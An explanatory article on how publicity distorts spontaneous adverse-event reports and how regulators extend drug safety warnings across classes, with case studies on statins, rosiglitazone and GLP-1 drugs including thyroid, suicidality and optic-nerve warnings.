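Companies can test a new drug on hERG channels before anyone takes it, but most rare harms have no such test. Regulators often learn of them from spontaneous reports, which tend to increase after bad publicity. This complicates decisions about a class, because the reports on drug B may partly result from the warning on drug A.

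### Reports without a denominator

The FDA keeps reports of adverse events in a database called FAERS. According to *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics*, reporting is voluntary except for manufacturers, which must forward any report they receive. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the event. In about 5% of reports, the reported side effect is the illness the drug was meant to treat, according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*. In March 2026 the FDA opened a public dashboard for the data. It gives near-real-time access to more than 32 million reports, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026).

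The database doesn't record how many people took each drug. It also can't show what proportion of cases went unreported, which varies between drugs. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, estimated the proportion reported for rhabdomyolysis with statins. They multiplied the rates found in a population study by national use of each drug to get an expected number of cases, then compared that with the number of reports. The FDA had received reports of roughly 5% of the hospital cases on atorvastatin, 14% on simvastatin and 31% on cerivastatin.

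Raw counts of reports can therefore mislead. In its 2001 petition for muscle warnings on all statins, Public Citizen cited 772 reports of rhabdomyolysis, of which 387 concerned cerivastatin, 187 simvastatin and 86 atorvastatin (Worst Pills, Best Pills gives the full list). The FDA eventually refused to put a boxed warning on the whole class. Pink Sheet's *AERS Database Cannot Determine Adverse Event Incidence* reports that the agency considered cerivastatin and high-dose simvastatin outliers.

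Analysts try to get around the missing denominator by asking whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

(a / b) / (c / d)

Here *a* is the number of reports of the event for the drug, *b* is the number of the drug's other reports, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs in the database. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), the usual rule is to flag a drug when there are at least three reports of the event and the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1.

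The table applies the formula to an invented drug whose true risk never changes.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicity | 20 | 1,980 | 5,000 | 995,000 | 2.0 |
| Publicity triples reports of the event for this drug | 60 | 1,980 | 5,000 | 995,000 | 6.0 |
| People report the drug's other side effects half as often | 20 | 990 | 5,000 | 995,000 | 4.0 |
| Publicity about a relative brings 5,000 more reports of the event | 20 | 1,980 | 10,000 | 995,000 | 1.0 |

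The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it does not correct for the effect of publicity. It runs from 1.3 to 3.1 before the publicity and from 4.7 to 7.8 after reports of the event triple. The extra reports make the inflated ratio look more certain.

### Before and after an alert

Stimulated reporting is the increase in reports that follows an alert, news coverage, a lawsuit or a patient campaign. The resulting distortion is called notoriety bias: a drug looks more strongly linked to a harm because people have heard of the link. In 2007 a team at the University of Bordeaux measured both in the French national database, before and after four safety alerts.

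| Drugs and harm | Reports before | Reports after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pergolide, heart valve disease | 0 | 63 | none | 9,400 |
| statins other than cerivastatin, rhabdomyolysis | 25 | 63 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| infliximab, tuberculosis | 2 | 7 | 1,500 | 430 |
| newer antipsychotics, stroke | 1 | 16 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Reports increased after all four alerts. The ratio for infliximab fell, but the first ratio was based on two reports and had a confidence interval of 130 to 18,000.

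Reports prompted by publicity can be true. Five of the 63 pergolide cases had happened before the alert, but nobody reported them at the time. The antipsychotic reports were more misleading before the alert than after it. Before the alert, a ratio of 0.10 made the drugs appear to prevent strokes, although dementia trials had found more strokes with one of them, olanzapine.

McAdams and colleagues estimated that the share of cerivastatin cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after a warning letter to doctors. Over the whole period, the share was about three times that for the other statins. If deaths followed the same pattern, the true gap in deaths was about 11-fold, not the 36-fold gap in reported deaths that was used as evidence against cerivastatin. The adjusted figure is close to the 12-fold gap in insurance records, but this agreement is not independent evidence because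 the estimate of reporting itself relied on patient records.

Larger American studies found little sign of stimulated reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting* (2014), Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues examined 100 drugs with FDA alerts. For 43 of them, they could also compare reports after the real alert with reports after a "sham alert", an invented date five quarters earlier. In the six months after the real alert, total reports rose by at least half for 7 of the 43 drugs. They also rose by at least half for 7 drugs in the six months after the sham alert.

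Hoffman and colleagues could also compare reports of the specific harm named in the alert, for 61 pairs of a drug and a harm over a full year. More surprisingly, these reports rose by at least half for only 17 pairs after the real alert, but for 33 after the sham. The median change was a fall of about 5% after real alerts and a rise of 59% after sham ones.

The timing of the sham alerts probably explains this. Each sham alert was dated a year before the real one. If reports were already climbing during that year, perhaps because the problem that worried the FDA was becoming known, they would rise after the sham alert too, and the real alert would seem to add nothing. The study is therefore better evidence that FDA alerts rarely accelerate an existing trend than that publicity has no effect.

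The study also required at least five reports of the specific harm in the quarter before the alert, which excluded any case like pergolide, where reports rose from none to 63. The study had no prescription data, so a fall in use could have hidden a rise in reports per patient. A company whose business was analysing FAERS data funded the work and employed four of the five authors.

Even so, some drugs showed large increases in reports. According to the supplement by Hoffman and colleagues, most involved the heart or blood vessels, but some involved suicidality and hostility. This is a reason for caution about the later reports of suicidality with GLP-1 drugs.

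*Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* compared reports on 31 drugs in the year before and the year after an alert or label change. Reports rose for 11 drugs and stayed level or fell for 20. The reporting odds ratio rose for 14 and fell for 17. The study's conclusion that notoriety bias does not exist in FAERS is too strong, because it rests on a test for a shift across the drugs as a group. Regulators usually have to judge a single drug after a controversy, and a group test can miss big rises for a few drugs when there are falls for the others.

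### Rosiglitazone and the reports that stopped

After the rosiglitazone controversy of 2007, the rate of reports of heart problems per patient in Canada hardly changed, but other reports became much rarer. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, by two employees of the manufacturer, divided the company's reports by the number of patients filling prescriptions. Between the period up to October 2007 and the three years after it, reports of all kinds fell from 13.4 to 5.7 a month per 100,000 patients, while heart reports went from 2.3 to 2.2.

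The reports would have looked more alarming to an analyst without the prescription data, because heart reports grew from 17% to 39% of the total. That would triple the reporting odds ratio if nothing else in the database changed. The increase would come from the fall in other reports, as in the third row of the invented example.

These rates do not rule out an effect of publicity on heart reports. Many of the patients at highest risk had probably stopped taking rosiglitazone, which should have reduced heart reports, and extra reporting may have offset that reduction. The "before" period also includes the five months after the meta-analysis appeared. The confidence intervals are wide, at 0.8 to 6.5 for the earlier heart rate and 0.5 to 8.9 for the later one.

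### Three effects on a drug's relatives

News about one drug can raise the number of reports on a related drug, hide a safety signal for it, or make it look safer by comparison. These effects can occur together and partly cancel each other out.

The statin figures from Bordeaux are the most direct evidence that reports spread to related drugs. After cerivastatin's withdrawal, rhabdomyolysis reports for the other statins rose from 25 to 63, and their ratio rose from 5.8 to 9.4. By a rough calculation, that is a 1.6-fold increase, with a confidence interval from about 0.95 to 2.8. The interval just includes 1, so chance could explain the change. An earlier American study, summarized by Hoffman and colleagues, also found more reports of the publicized harms with statins after FDA warnings. The evidence for this spread is fairly good for statins, but it comes from one of the most notorious withdrawals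 on record.

If reports on drug B appear only after the warning on drug A, they may reflect a shared harm that doctors have just learned to recognize, or the background rate of an event that doctors now report. A regulator may take these reports as confirmation of a class effect, but can't tell from their number which explanation is right.

A class alert can also make the newest drug look worst. Suppose an old drug has 10,000 reports, 100 of them about a particular adverse event, and a new one has 200 reports, 2 of them about the same event. If a news story adds 10 reports of the event for each drug, the event's share rises from 1.0% to 1.1% for the old drug and from 1.0% to 5.7% for the new one. Something like this happened to escitalopram after a television programme. The programme added few reports, but they had a large relative effect because the drug had only recently reached the market.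 Researchers who allowed for time on the market saw no obvious differences between the SSRIs.

The second effect is masking, in which many reports on other drugs hide a signal. Publicity about A adds to *c*, the background reports of the event, so B's ratio falls even though nothing about B has changed. Hiding the signal took 5,000 extra reports in the invented example, but fewer can matter when an event is rarely reported. If the whole database had only 100 reports of an event, 300 more for drug A would cut B's ratio to about a quarter.

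*Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses* (2014) examined almost 50,000 combinations of drugs and events in the European database and Pfizer's own, and found that significant masking was rare and mostly affected events with few reports. Masking can still matter in particular cases. When the Bordeaux team left out reports involving anticoagulants, which have many stroke reports, the antipsychotics' ratio after the alert rose from 1.1 to 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). But *Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants* cites an earlier analysis in which removing drugs that prevent clots made a negligible difference.

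Masking is a greater risk when analysts compare a drug only with its own class, because one drug can dominate a small pool. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, published in September 2026, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the pool. Using methylphenidate alone as the comparison amplified the signals for the other drugs 4.8-fold.

The third effect appears when someone compares A and B directly. Suppose the two drugs are equally dangerous and each has 2,000 reports, 20 of which describe a particular event. If publicity triples A's reports of that event, B's ratio relative to A falls from 1 to 0.33, and B looks three times as safe. Doctors might then switch patients to B for no good reason. Bai, Douros and Gravel investigate this kind of comparison, for the glitazones and cardiovascular events, in *Masking in Active Comparator Designs in Pharmacovigilance*.

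There is less direct evidence for false reassurance than for the ripple, but the rise in cerivastatin reporting indicates how large it could be. If the share of cases reported for A rises from 14.8% to 35.0% and B's share stays the same, the apparent gap between them grows by a factor of 2.4. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare drugs at all. They say a comparison would require evidence that people report harms from both drugs equally readily, which is unlikely just after one of them has been in the news.

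### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is to count only the reports received before the news. Those reports can't be a response to it, so a signal for B among them is much better evidence of a class effect than one that appears later. But there may be very few of them. The French database had no pergolide reports before the alert and only two for infliximab. The news may also come out on several dates. For rosiglitazone, Canadian doctors saw the meta-analysis in May 2007 and official warnings in June 2007, November 2007 and November 2010.

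A second approach is to check whether reports of unpublicized events also rose. If headache reports on B rise as fast as reports of the publicized event, people are probably just reporting more about B. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, published in October 2026, uses headache, nausea, fatigue and muscle pain as such checks, though for a different problem.

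But steady headache reports don't rule out notoriety bias. In the earlier statin study, reports of the publicized harms increased without a general increase in reporting, so headache reports would not have shown the bias. A better comparison would be an equally frightening event that has not been in the news, if one exists.

Analysts can counter masking by removing the reports on drug A, or on a whole group of drugs, from the background. *A Method for the Minimization of Competition Bias in Signal Detection* (2016) looks for masking by drug classes as well as by single drugs. Removing these reports corrects *c* but leaves the stimulated reports in *a*. It also gives analysts another choice that can change the result, so they should publish the ratio with and without the removal.

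They can also leave out reports from lawyers. In 2026, *Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia* found that lawyers had submitted a substantial share of its cases, and tested how much this affected the results. But lawsuits also prompt patients and doctors to file reports, which look like any others.

Prescription data can supply the missing denominator, as in the Canadian work, but not the cases nobody reported. They also don't help much once a drug is hardly used. In the update of *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, the rate of heart reports for 2011 and 2012 was 5.0 a month per 100,000 patients, more than double the earlier figure. There were only 32 reports of any kind in those two years, so the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 65.

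For common harms, the best way to avoid distortion from publicity is to use a cohort instead of reports. A cohort is a defined group of patients whose records show both who took the drug and who became ill. A hospital admission for a heart attack enters the records whether or not anyone suspects the drug. Cohorts are much less useful for very rare harms because they include few cases, as in the insurance study of rhabdomyolysis.

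Publicity can bias a cohort study too. After a warning about A, doctors may move their highest-risk patients to B, which makes B look worse, or examine patients on B more closely and find disease they would otherwise have missed. Researchers can avoid both problems by ending the study period on the day of the news. This works better in a cohort than in a database of reports, because a cohort's records from before the news include cases that nobody had connected with the drug.

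## GLP-1 drugs: thyroid tumours, suicidality and sudden vision loss

GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, have carried warnings about thyroid tumours, suicidal thoughts and sudden loss of vision. The thyroid warning came from experiments on rats and mice, and the suicidality warning came from older weight-loss drugs that work in other ways. The vision warning came from human studies, mostly of one drug in the class, semaglutide. Spontaneous reports about GLP-1 drugs are especially hard to interpret because the drugs have had so much publicity.

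GLP-1 is a hormone that the intestine releases after a meal. Drugs that mimic it make the body release more insulin and slow the passage of food through the gut (FDA, 2024). They also act on parts of the brain that regulate appetite. The FDA approved the first one, exenatide, for type 2 diabetes in 2005. Three later ones have separate brand names for diabetes and weight loss: liraglutide (Victoza and Saxenda), semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound). Tirzepatide also mimics a second gut hormone.

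### Tumours in rats and mice

The thyroid contains C cells, which make the hormone calcitonin. Before liraglutide reached the US market, long studies in rats and mice found that it caused C-cell tumours at blood levels similar to those in patients. Rodent C cells have many GLP-1 receptors, and activating them makes the cells release calcitonin and multiply, so the tumours in rodents result from the drug acting on its intended target. Human C cells have far fewer of these receptors. Monkeys given liraglutide for 20 months, at more than 60 times the human exposure, showed no overgrowth of C cells.

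The FDA approved liraglutide in January 2010 with a boxed warning about thyroid C-cell tumours. It contraindicated the drug for anyone with a personal or family history of medullary thyroid carcinoma, the human cancer of C cells, and for people with MEN 2, an inherited condition that causes this cancer. The agency also ordered a registry of medullary thyroid carcinoma cases, to run for at least 15 years.

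Semaglutide, dulaglutide and tirzepatide later received the same boxed warning, but each had caused C-cell tumours in its own rodent studies, so the FDA did not have to extrapolate from liraglutide. It did extrapolate to albiglutide, since withdrawn from sale. Rats and mice made antibodies that cleared albiglutide from their blood, so nobody could test whether it caused tumours in them.

Two drugs, lixisenatide and the original twice-daily form of exenatide, reached the market without the boxed warning. The usual explanation is that they activate the receptor for only part of the day, while the others activate it continuously. A long-acting form of exenatide did receive the boxed warning, so the same molecule had different warnings depending on how long each dose lasted. The distinction is imperfect, because benign C-cell tumours were also more common in female rats given ordinary exenatide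 than in untreated ones.

### The human evidence on thyroid cancer

Medullary thyroid carcinoma affects only about two people per million a year. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 65 cases, or some 22 million patient-years of follow-up, to detect a doubling of that rate, and no trial will ever be that large.

Calcitonin is easier to study than thyroid cancer, which is rare. If GLP-1 drugs stimulated human C cells as they do rodent ones, calcitonin should rise long before any tumour appears. In LEADER, a heart trial of liraglutide with 9,340 patients, it did not rise over up to five years. This is better evidence than the small number of cancers, just as a normal QT interval is better evidence about a drug's risk than the absence of a rare rhythm disorder in a few thousand patients.

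Observational studies have had conflicting results. In 2023 Julien Bezin and colleagues compared 2,562 French diabetes patients who had thyroid cancer with 45,184 who did not. Using a GLP-1 drug for one to three years was associated with a 58% higher rate of thyroid cancer of all kinds (95% confidence interval 27% to 95%) and a 78% higher rate of medullary cancer (4% to 205%). Most thyroid cancers do not arise from C cells, so the rodent mechanism cannot explain the increase in thyroid cancer of all kinds. Doctors who know about the warning may examine the thyroid more often in patients on these drugs and find small cancers they would otherwise have missed.

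The PRAC, the European safety committee, reviewed the French study with other evidence and concluded in October 2023 that the evidence did not support a causal link with thyroid cancer. European labels mention the rodent tumours but have no equivalent of the American boxed warning. In 2024 Björn Pasternak published a comparison of 145,410 Scandinavian patients on GLP-1 drugs with 291,667 on DPP-4 inhibitors, another kind of diabetes drug. The hazard ratio was 0.93 for all thyroid cancer (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.31) and 1.19 for medullary cancer (0.37 to 3.86). The result for all thyroid cancer is reassuring, but the estimate for medullary cancer is too imprecise to rule out a large increase in risk.

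The boxed warning is therefore probably wrong if it is taken to mean that these drugs commonly cause thyroid cancer in people. It could still be right about a very small risk, because doubling the rate of medullary thyroid cancer would add only about two cases a year for every million people treated.

### A box on a drug that does nothing in rodents

Orforglipron (Foundayo) is a weight-loss pill that the FDA approved in 2026. It is a small synthetic molecule, unlike the other drugs, which are modified versions of natural hormones. It activates the human GLP-1 receptor but not the rat or mouse version, which differs where the drug binds.

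Orforglipron's July 2026 FDA label still carries the boxed warning about thyroid tumours. According to the warning, the drug is inactive in rats and mice and caused no tumours in them, but it does activate the human receptor, and nobody has determined whether the tumours seen with other GLP-1 drugs matter for people. The contraindications are the same as for liraglutide.

The rodent studies could neither confirm nor rule out the hazard, because rats' GLP-1 receptors do not respond to orforglipron. In a thorough QT study, investigators give moxifloxacin, which is known to prolong the QT interval, to prove that they could have detected an effect. Studies in unresponsive rats cannot provide that kind of proof.

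Extending the boxed warning to orforglipron was consistent with the FDA's reasoning about the other drugs. If the danger comes from activating the human receptor all day, orforglipron should share it. Requiring tumours in rodents would also have rewarded companies for choosing molecules that don't work in rodents, a trait that has no bearing on safety in people. But almost no evidence could now overturn the presumption against the drug. It can't be tested in rodents because it doesn't work in them, human cases are too rare, and liraglutide got the warning despite a reassuring study in monkeys.

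The presumption does little harm if it is wrong. MEN 2 affects roughly one person in 30,000, so the contraindication excludes few patients. The boxed warning does not seem to deter many others either. BioSpace's *FDA orders class-wide GLP-1 label update* reports 2025 revenue of $36.51 billion for the tirzepatide brands and $36.19 billion for the semaglutide brands, all of which carried the thyroid warning.

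### Rimonabant and the weight-loss drugs

Until 2026, the weight-loss brands Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound had a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but the diabetes brands containing the same substances (Ozempic, Victoza and Mounjaro, respectively) did not. According to the FDA (2026), the warning came from reports about "a variety of older medicines used or studied for weight loss".

The best-known of these older drugs, rimonabant, reduces appetite by blocking CB1, the brain receptor through which cannabis acts. European regulators approved it in 2006. In June 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 0 against approving it in the United States, after an analysis of its trials found that the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.9 times as high on rimonabant as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.1). In October 2008 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending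 rimonabant because it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders. As a result, a heart trial with 18,695 patients stopped early. Four patients on rimonabant and one on placebo had died by suicide in that trial.

The harm probably came from blocking the CB1 receptor, since taranabant, another CB1 blocker, also caused psychiatric side effects, and its manufacturer abandoned it. That would justify a warning on every CB1 blocker, but it is a poor reason to suspect drugs that act on a different receptor. Regulators had better grounds for a suicidality warning on some other weight-loss products, because these contain bupropion, an antidepressant, or topiramate, an antiepileptic, and both classes already carried warnings.

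There was some case for grouping drugs by use. Any drug that changes appetite through the brain might also change mood, and people with obesity have higher rates of depression. But semaglutide reaches the brain whether it is sold as Ozempic or Wegovy. Dose does not explain the difference in labels well either, because Zepbound and Mounjaro have the same maximum dose, although Saxenda's is higher than Victoza's. Separating the uses made sense for the asthma inhalers because the accompanying steroid seemed to change the danger. There is no comparable difference between patients taking the same dose of tirzepatide for diabetes and for obesity.

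### Two ways to make the labels agree

In July 2023 European and American regulators began reviewing GLP-1 drugs after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking them. The FDA's preliminary review of January 2024 found no evidence that the drugs caused such thoughts, but had too few cases to rule out a small risk. The PRAC found no causal link in April 2024.

The FDA then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, 60,338 of them on a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. It also compared people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with those who had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, 2,243,138 people in all, and found no increase in intentional self-harm with GLP-1 drugs. The cohort ended in September 2023, two months after the reviews began, so later publicity could not have affected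 the results.

On 13 January 2026 the agency asked the makers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning. Its announcement gives no risk ratio or confidence interval for either analysis, so readers cannot tell how large an increase in risk the data rule out. Everyone in the cohort had diabetes, although the warning was on the weight-loss products. Major trials of semaglutide for weight loss also excluded people with recent severe depression or a past suicide attempt, so the evidence is weaker for the patients doctors would worry about most. It is still far better than the evidence for the warning, which came from other drugs.

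Six weeks earlier, on 1 December 2025, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had moved in the opposite direction, aligning the warning across all the GLP-1 drugs on the Australian market, including dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Australian Pharmacist reports that the TGA had consulted its Advisory Committee on Medicines in June. According to the TGA, the committee found the evidence insufficient to support a link. But Australian labels were inconsistent, and the committee advised making them uniform, with wording that did "not imply a causal association but reflect a class level awareness".

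Under the new text, doctors were to monitor patients for suicidal thoughts and to weigh the benefits and risks before treating anyone who already had them. By then the regulator had 72 reports of suicidal ideation (Wisbey, 2025, *TGA issues weight-loss drug safety alerts*). Wisbey also cites an estimate that sales were enough to treat 18 in every 1,000 Australians, or nearly half a million people. If 3% of them would have suicidal thoughts in a given year anyway, that is about 15,000 people, so the 72 reports are almost no help in judging whether the drugs are to blame.

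The two regulators agreed that the labels should be consistent and that nobody had shown a causal link. The FDA's solution was better. The Australian committee wanted to acknowledge public concern without causing undue alarm, but a doctor who reads an instruction to weigh the risks will reasonably assume that a risk exists. Australia, however, acted before the FDA had announced its final results. Orforglipron's label, written after those results, has no suicidality warning even though the drug is for weight loss.

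### Semaglutide and the optic nerve

Non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION) occurs when too little blood reaches the front of the optic nerve. The patient suddenly and painlessly loses some or all vision in one eye, and often notices the loss on waking. Joseph Rizzo, a neuro-ophthalmologist quoted in CBS News' *GLP-1 drugs, popular for weight loss, get FDA warning*, says the loss tends to be irreversible.

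In July 2024 Rizzo and his colleagues published a study of patients at one neuro-ophthalmology clinic. Among those with type 2 diabetes, the hazard ratio for NAION was 4.28 on semaglutide compared with drugs outside the GLP-1 class (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 11.29). Among those with overweight or obesity, it was 7.64 (2.21 to 26.36). Each comparison included only 23 cases. The patients were also unrepresentative of semaglutide users in general, because people usually see a neuro-ophthalmologist when something is already wrong with their vision.

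Later studies found smaller effects, and some found none. The results could depend on how researchers defined the disease. In a large American study of people with type 2 diabetes, semaglutide carried no more risk than empagliflozin under a broad definition of NAION, but 2.27 times the risk under a strict one.

The PRAC reviewed semaglutide from January to June 2025. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that adults with diabetes who take the drug have about twice the risk of NAION, or about one extra case per 10,000 people treated for a year. The committee added NAION to semaglutide's label and told patients who develop it to stop the drug. The review covered only semaglutide, so it did not clear the other GLP-1 drugs.

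The UK adopted the same warning in February 2026. The MHRA's *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)* (2026) notes that the European review had not covered the other drugs, and that the agency was still examining the evidence on them. The agency had received three British reports suggesting NAION with semaglutide since 2018, while pharmacies had dispensed about 10.2 million packs in five years. The lowest estimate the MHRA cites for the normal rate in people with diabetes is 11.4 cases per 100,000 a year. At that rate, if a pack lasts four weeks, about 90 of these patients would have had NAION even if semaglutide did not cause it, so doctors evidently reported very few of the cases.

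### Australia's graded wording

The Australian committee considered NAION in October 2025. According to the TGA, it concluded that the evidence may support a link with semaglutide, but not with dulaglutide or tirzepatide, and noted that most of the research had been about semaglutide.

In 2026 the regulator nevertheless put NAION on the labels of all the GLP-1 drugs sold in Australia, though the wording differs. According to the TGA, only semaglutide's label has a formal precaution, which mentions the studies showing an increased risk and instructs doctors to stop the drug if they confirm NAION. Liraglutide's label lists it as a side effect reported with GLP-1 drugs, "including liraglutide". The labels of dulaglutide and tirzepatide say only that cases have occurred with products of this type.

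This grading shows doctors where the evidence is strongest, but they could easily mistake it for a ranking of the drugs by danger, which the Australian reports do not support. Of 36 reports of this kind of optic nerve damage, 23 (64%) concerned semaglutide, 10 (28%) tirzepatide and 3 liraglutide. By the figures Wisbey gives, semaglutide had 63% of Australian GLP-1 sales in the year to April 2025 and tirzepatide had 31%. The match between shares of reports and sales is only rough evidence, because the two cover different periods. But semaglutide had also received nearly all the publicity, which should have raised its share of reports.

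A study of older adults with type 2 diabetes outside Australia likewise found no sharp difference between semaglutide and liraglutide. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use Associated with Increased Risk of NAION* gives hazard ratios for NAION of 1.39 for semaglutide and 1.25 for liraglutide, compared with other diabetes drugs.

### Fifteen cases and a warning for the whole class

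On 9 November 2026 the FDA ordered the makers of every GLP-1 drug to add NAION to the "Warnings and precautions" section of their labels (FDA, *MedWatch Alert*, 2026). The order covers tirzepatide and orforglipron as well as the older drugs.

The agency had combined 126 randomized trials with 134,253 patients. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that the trials contained only 15 probable cases of NAION, 10 in patients on a GLP-1 drug and 5 in patients on placebo. The rates per 100,000 patient-years were 6.4 on GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 in the comparison group, which also included patients on other diabetes drugs, none of whom had NAION. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of about 1.7 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 4.9). If the drugs had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of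 10 or more of the 15 cases occurring in patients taking them.

The FDA also compared people with type 2 diabetes who had started different drugs between 2019 and 2024. The table shows the agency's results alongside those of a meta-analysis by other researchers, *Association Between GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (2026).

| Evidence | GLP-1 drugs compared with | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
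|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 126 trials | placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.7 | 0.6 to 4.9 |
| FDA, patient records | SGLT2 inhibitors | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.54 |
| FDA, patient records | DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.43 | 1.02 to 2.01 |
| Meta-analysis, trials only | various | 2.36 | 0.85 to 6.53 |
| Meta-analysis, other studies | various | 1.64 | 1.15 to 2.35 |

The FDA's two results from patient records are both compatible with an increase in NAION risk of about 30%, so they don't contradict each other, even though only one is statistically significant. Every estimate in the table is above 1, which makes some increase more likely than not. However, the significant estimates all come from studies without random assignment, and people take GLP-1 drugs for conditions that themselves raise the risk of NAION, such as diabetes and sleep apnoea. The trials avoid that problem but are far too small. Detecting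 a ratio of 1.7 takes about 110 cases, more than seven times as many as the FDA found.

Animal studies did not reveal how the drugs might cause NAION. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) suggests that a rapid fall in blood sugar may contribute. If so, the risk would depend on how fast a patient's blood sugar falls, and drugs outside the class might carry the same risk.

The FDA included every drug on the grounds that there had been reports of NAION with each one on the market, according to the safety communication quoted in FOX 5 NY's *What is NAION?*. This is weak evidence of a class effect, because at the rate in the FDA's own cohort, about 30 per 100,000 a year, a million people with diabetes would have about 300 cases a year whichever drug they took. A better argument is that 15 cases spread over the whole class cannot show that any one drug is safer than the others. The FDA's advisers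 had faced the same difficulty with antidepressants in 2004.

### The makers' replies

Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide and liraglutide, correctly told CBS News that the data "do not establish a cause-and-effect relationship". But the FDA described the risk only as potential, and it can require a warning without proof of causation.

Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide, dulaglutide and orforglipron, correctly said that the FDA's announcement "does not reference any findings specific to Lilly medicines". A class warning treats Lilly's drugs like those of its main competitor, on which most of the research was done. But with so few cases in the trials, Lilly could not have shown that its drugs were safer even if they were. Both companies face lawsuits over the condition, which may prompt more reports of it. Nearly 100 had been filed in New Jersey since 2025, according to PhillyVoice's *GLP-1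 drugs must now carry warning labels* (2026).

The wider warning is easy to defend because it requires little of patients and doctors. Patients should report sudden vision loss at once, and doctors should consider stopping the drug if NAION develops, but the warning doesn't restrict anyone's treatment beforehand. It also makes a patient who loses sight in one eye on semaglutide less likely to switch to tirzepatide in the belief that it is safe for the other eye. A warning on semaglutide alone might encourage that switch.

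Deterring patients from treatment would do much more harm. In a large trial of semaglutide in people with heart disease and overweight or obesity, 6.5% of those on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death over about 40 months, compared with 8.0% on placebo. That is about 45 fewer events a year for every 10,000 people treated. The same number of people would have one extra case of NAION a year by the European estimate, or about a quarter of a case by the FDA's trial figures.

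Doctors may be able to reduce even that small risk with an eye examination. The Australian committee noted that about 97% of people with NAION have a "disc at risk", an anatomical feature of the optic nerve that an optometrist can usually detect. For a patient without it, the choice between semaglutide and tirzepatide probably changes the risk of NAION very little.

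## Which grounds for widening a warning held up

The vision warning on GLP-1 drugs is too recent to judge, but researchers have tested many of the earlier class warnings. The table groups the cases by the main ground on which regulators decided how far a warning should extend: a shared target, structure, medical use or property that companies could measure, or a lack of data on the other drugs. The last rows are cases in which regulators judged one drug on its own data. A dash means no correction is known.

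| First drug and harm | Ground | Scope chosen | Later evidence | Verdict | Years until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLT2 inhibitors, ketoacidosis | target | whole class | trials in type 1 diabetes confirmed the risk | right | – |
| Salmeterol, asthma deaths | target | all long-acting beta agonists | no detectable increase in serious events if taken with a steroid | too wide for combination inhalers | 14 |
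| Tofacitinib, heart events and cancer | target, no data on others | JAK inhibitors for inflammatory diseases | early observational support for baricitinib | open | – |
| Canagliflozin, amputations (EU) | target, poor data on others | mild caution on two relatives | no clear increase with either | probably too wide | – |
| Liraglutide, thyroid tumours (US) | target | nearly all GLP-1 drugs | no rise in calcitonin, cancer too rare to count | open | – |
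| Oral estrogen and progestogen, several harms | target, no data on others | all estrogen products | no sign of these harms with low-dose vaginal products | too wide for vaginal products | 23 |
| Some statins, memory loss and depression | target, partial data | all statins | no increase in blinded trials | too wide | contrary evidence after 17 |
| Fluoroquinolones, tendon rupture | structure | all taken by mouth or injection | size of risk may differ between drugs | right | – |
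| Fluoroquinolones, aortic damage | structure, supposed mechanism | whole class | no increase in some of the best-matched studies | doubtful | – |
| Rofecoxib, heart attacks (US) | use, no data on most others | all prescription NSAIDs but aspirin | diclofenac as risky as coxibs, no increase with naproxen | right for diclofenac, doubtful for naproxen | 10, in part |
| Rofecoxib, heart attacks (EU) | membership of the coxib group | strict rule for coxibs only | diclofenac as risky as coxibs | too narrow | 8 |
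| Paroxetine, suicidality | use, no data on some others | all antidepressants | similar risk in young adults, none over 24 | supported for the young | 3 (young adults added) |
| Rosiglitazone, heart attacks | use | heart trials for all new diabetes drugs | no increase of the kind feared | presumption wrong | 11 |
| Rimonabant and others, suicidality | use | GLP-1 brands for weight loss | no increase in 91 trials | too wide | 11 |
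| Terfenadine, fatal heart rhythm | measurable property | tests for nearly all new drugs | no new drug withdrawn for this harm from 2005 to at least 2021 | held up, at some cost in lost drugs | – |
| Cerivastatin, muscle breakdown | its own data | one drug | much higher rate in patient records | right | – |
| Rosiglitazone, heart attacks | its own data | one drug | difference from pioglitazone unconfirmed | open | 3 |
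| Canagliflozin, amputations (US) | its own data | one drug | smaller excess in a later trial | probably right, but risk overstated | 3 |

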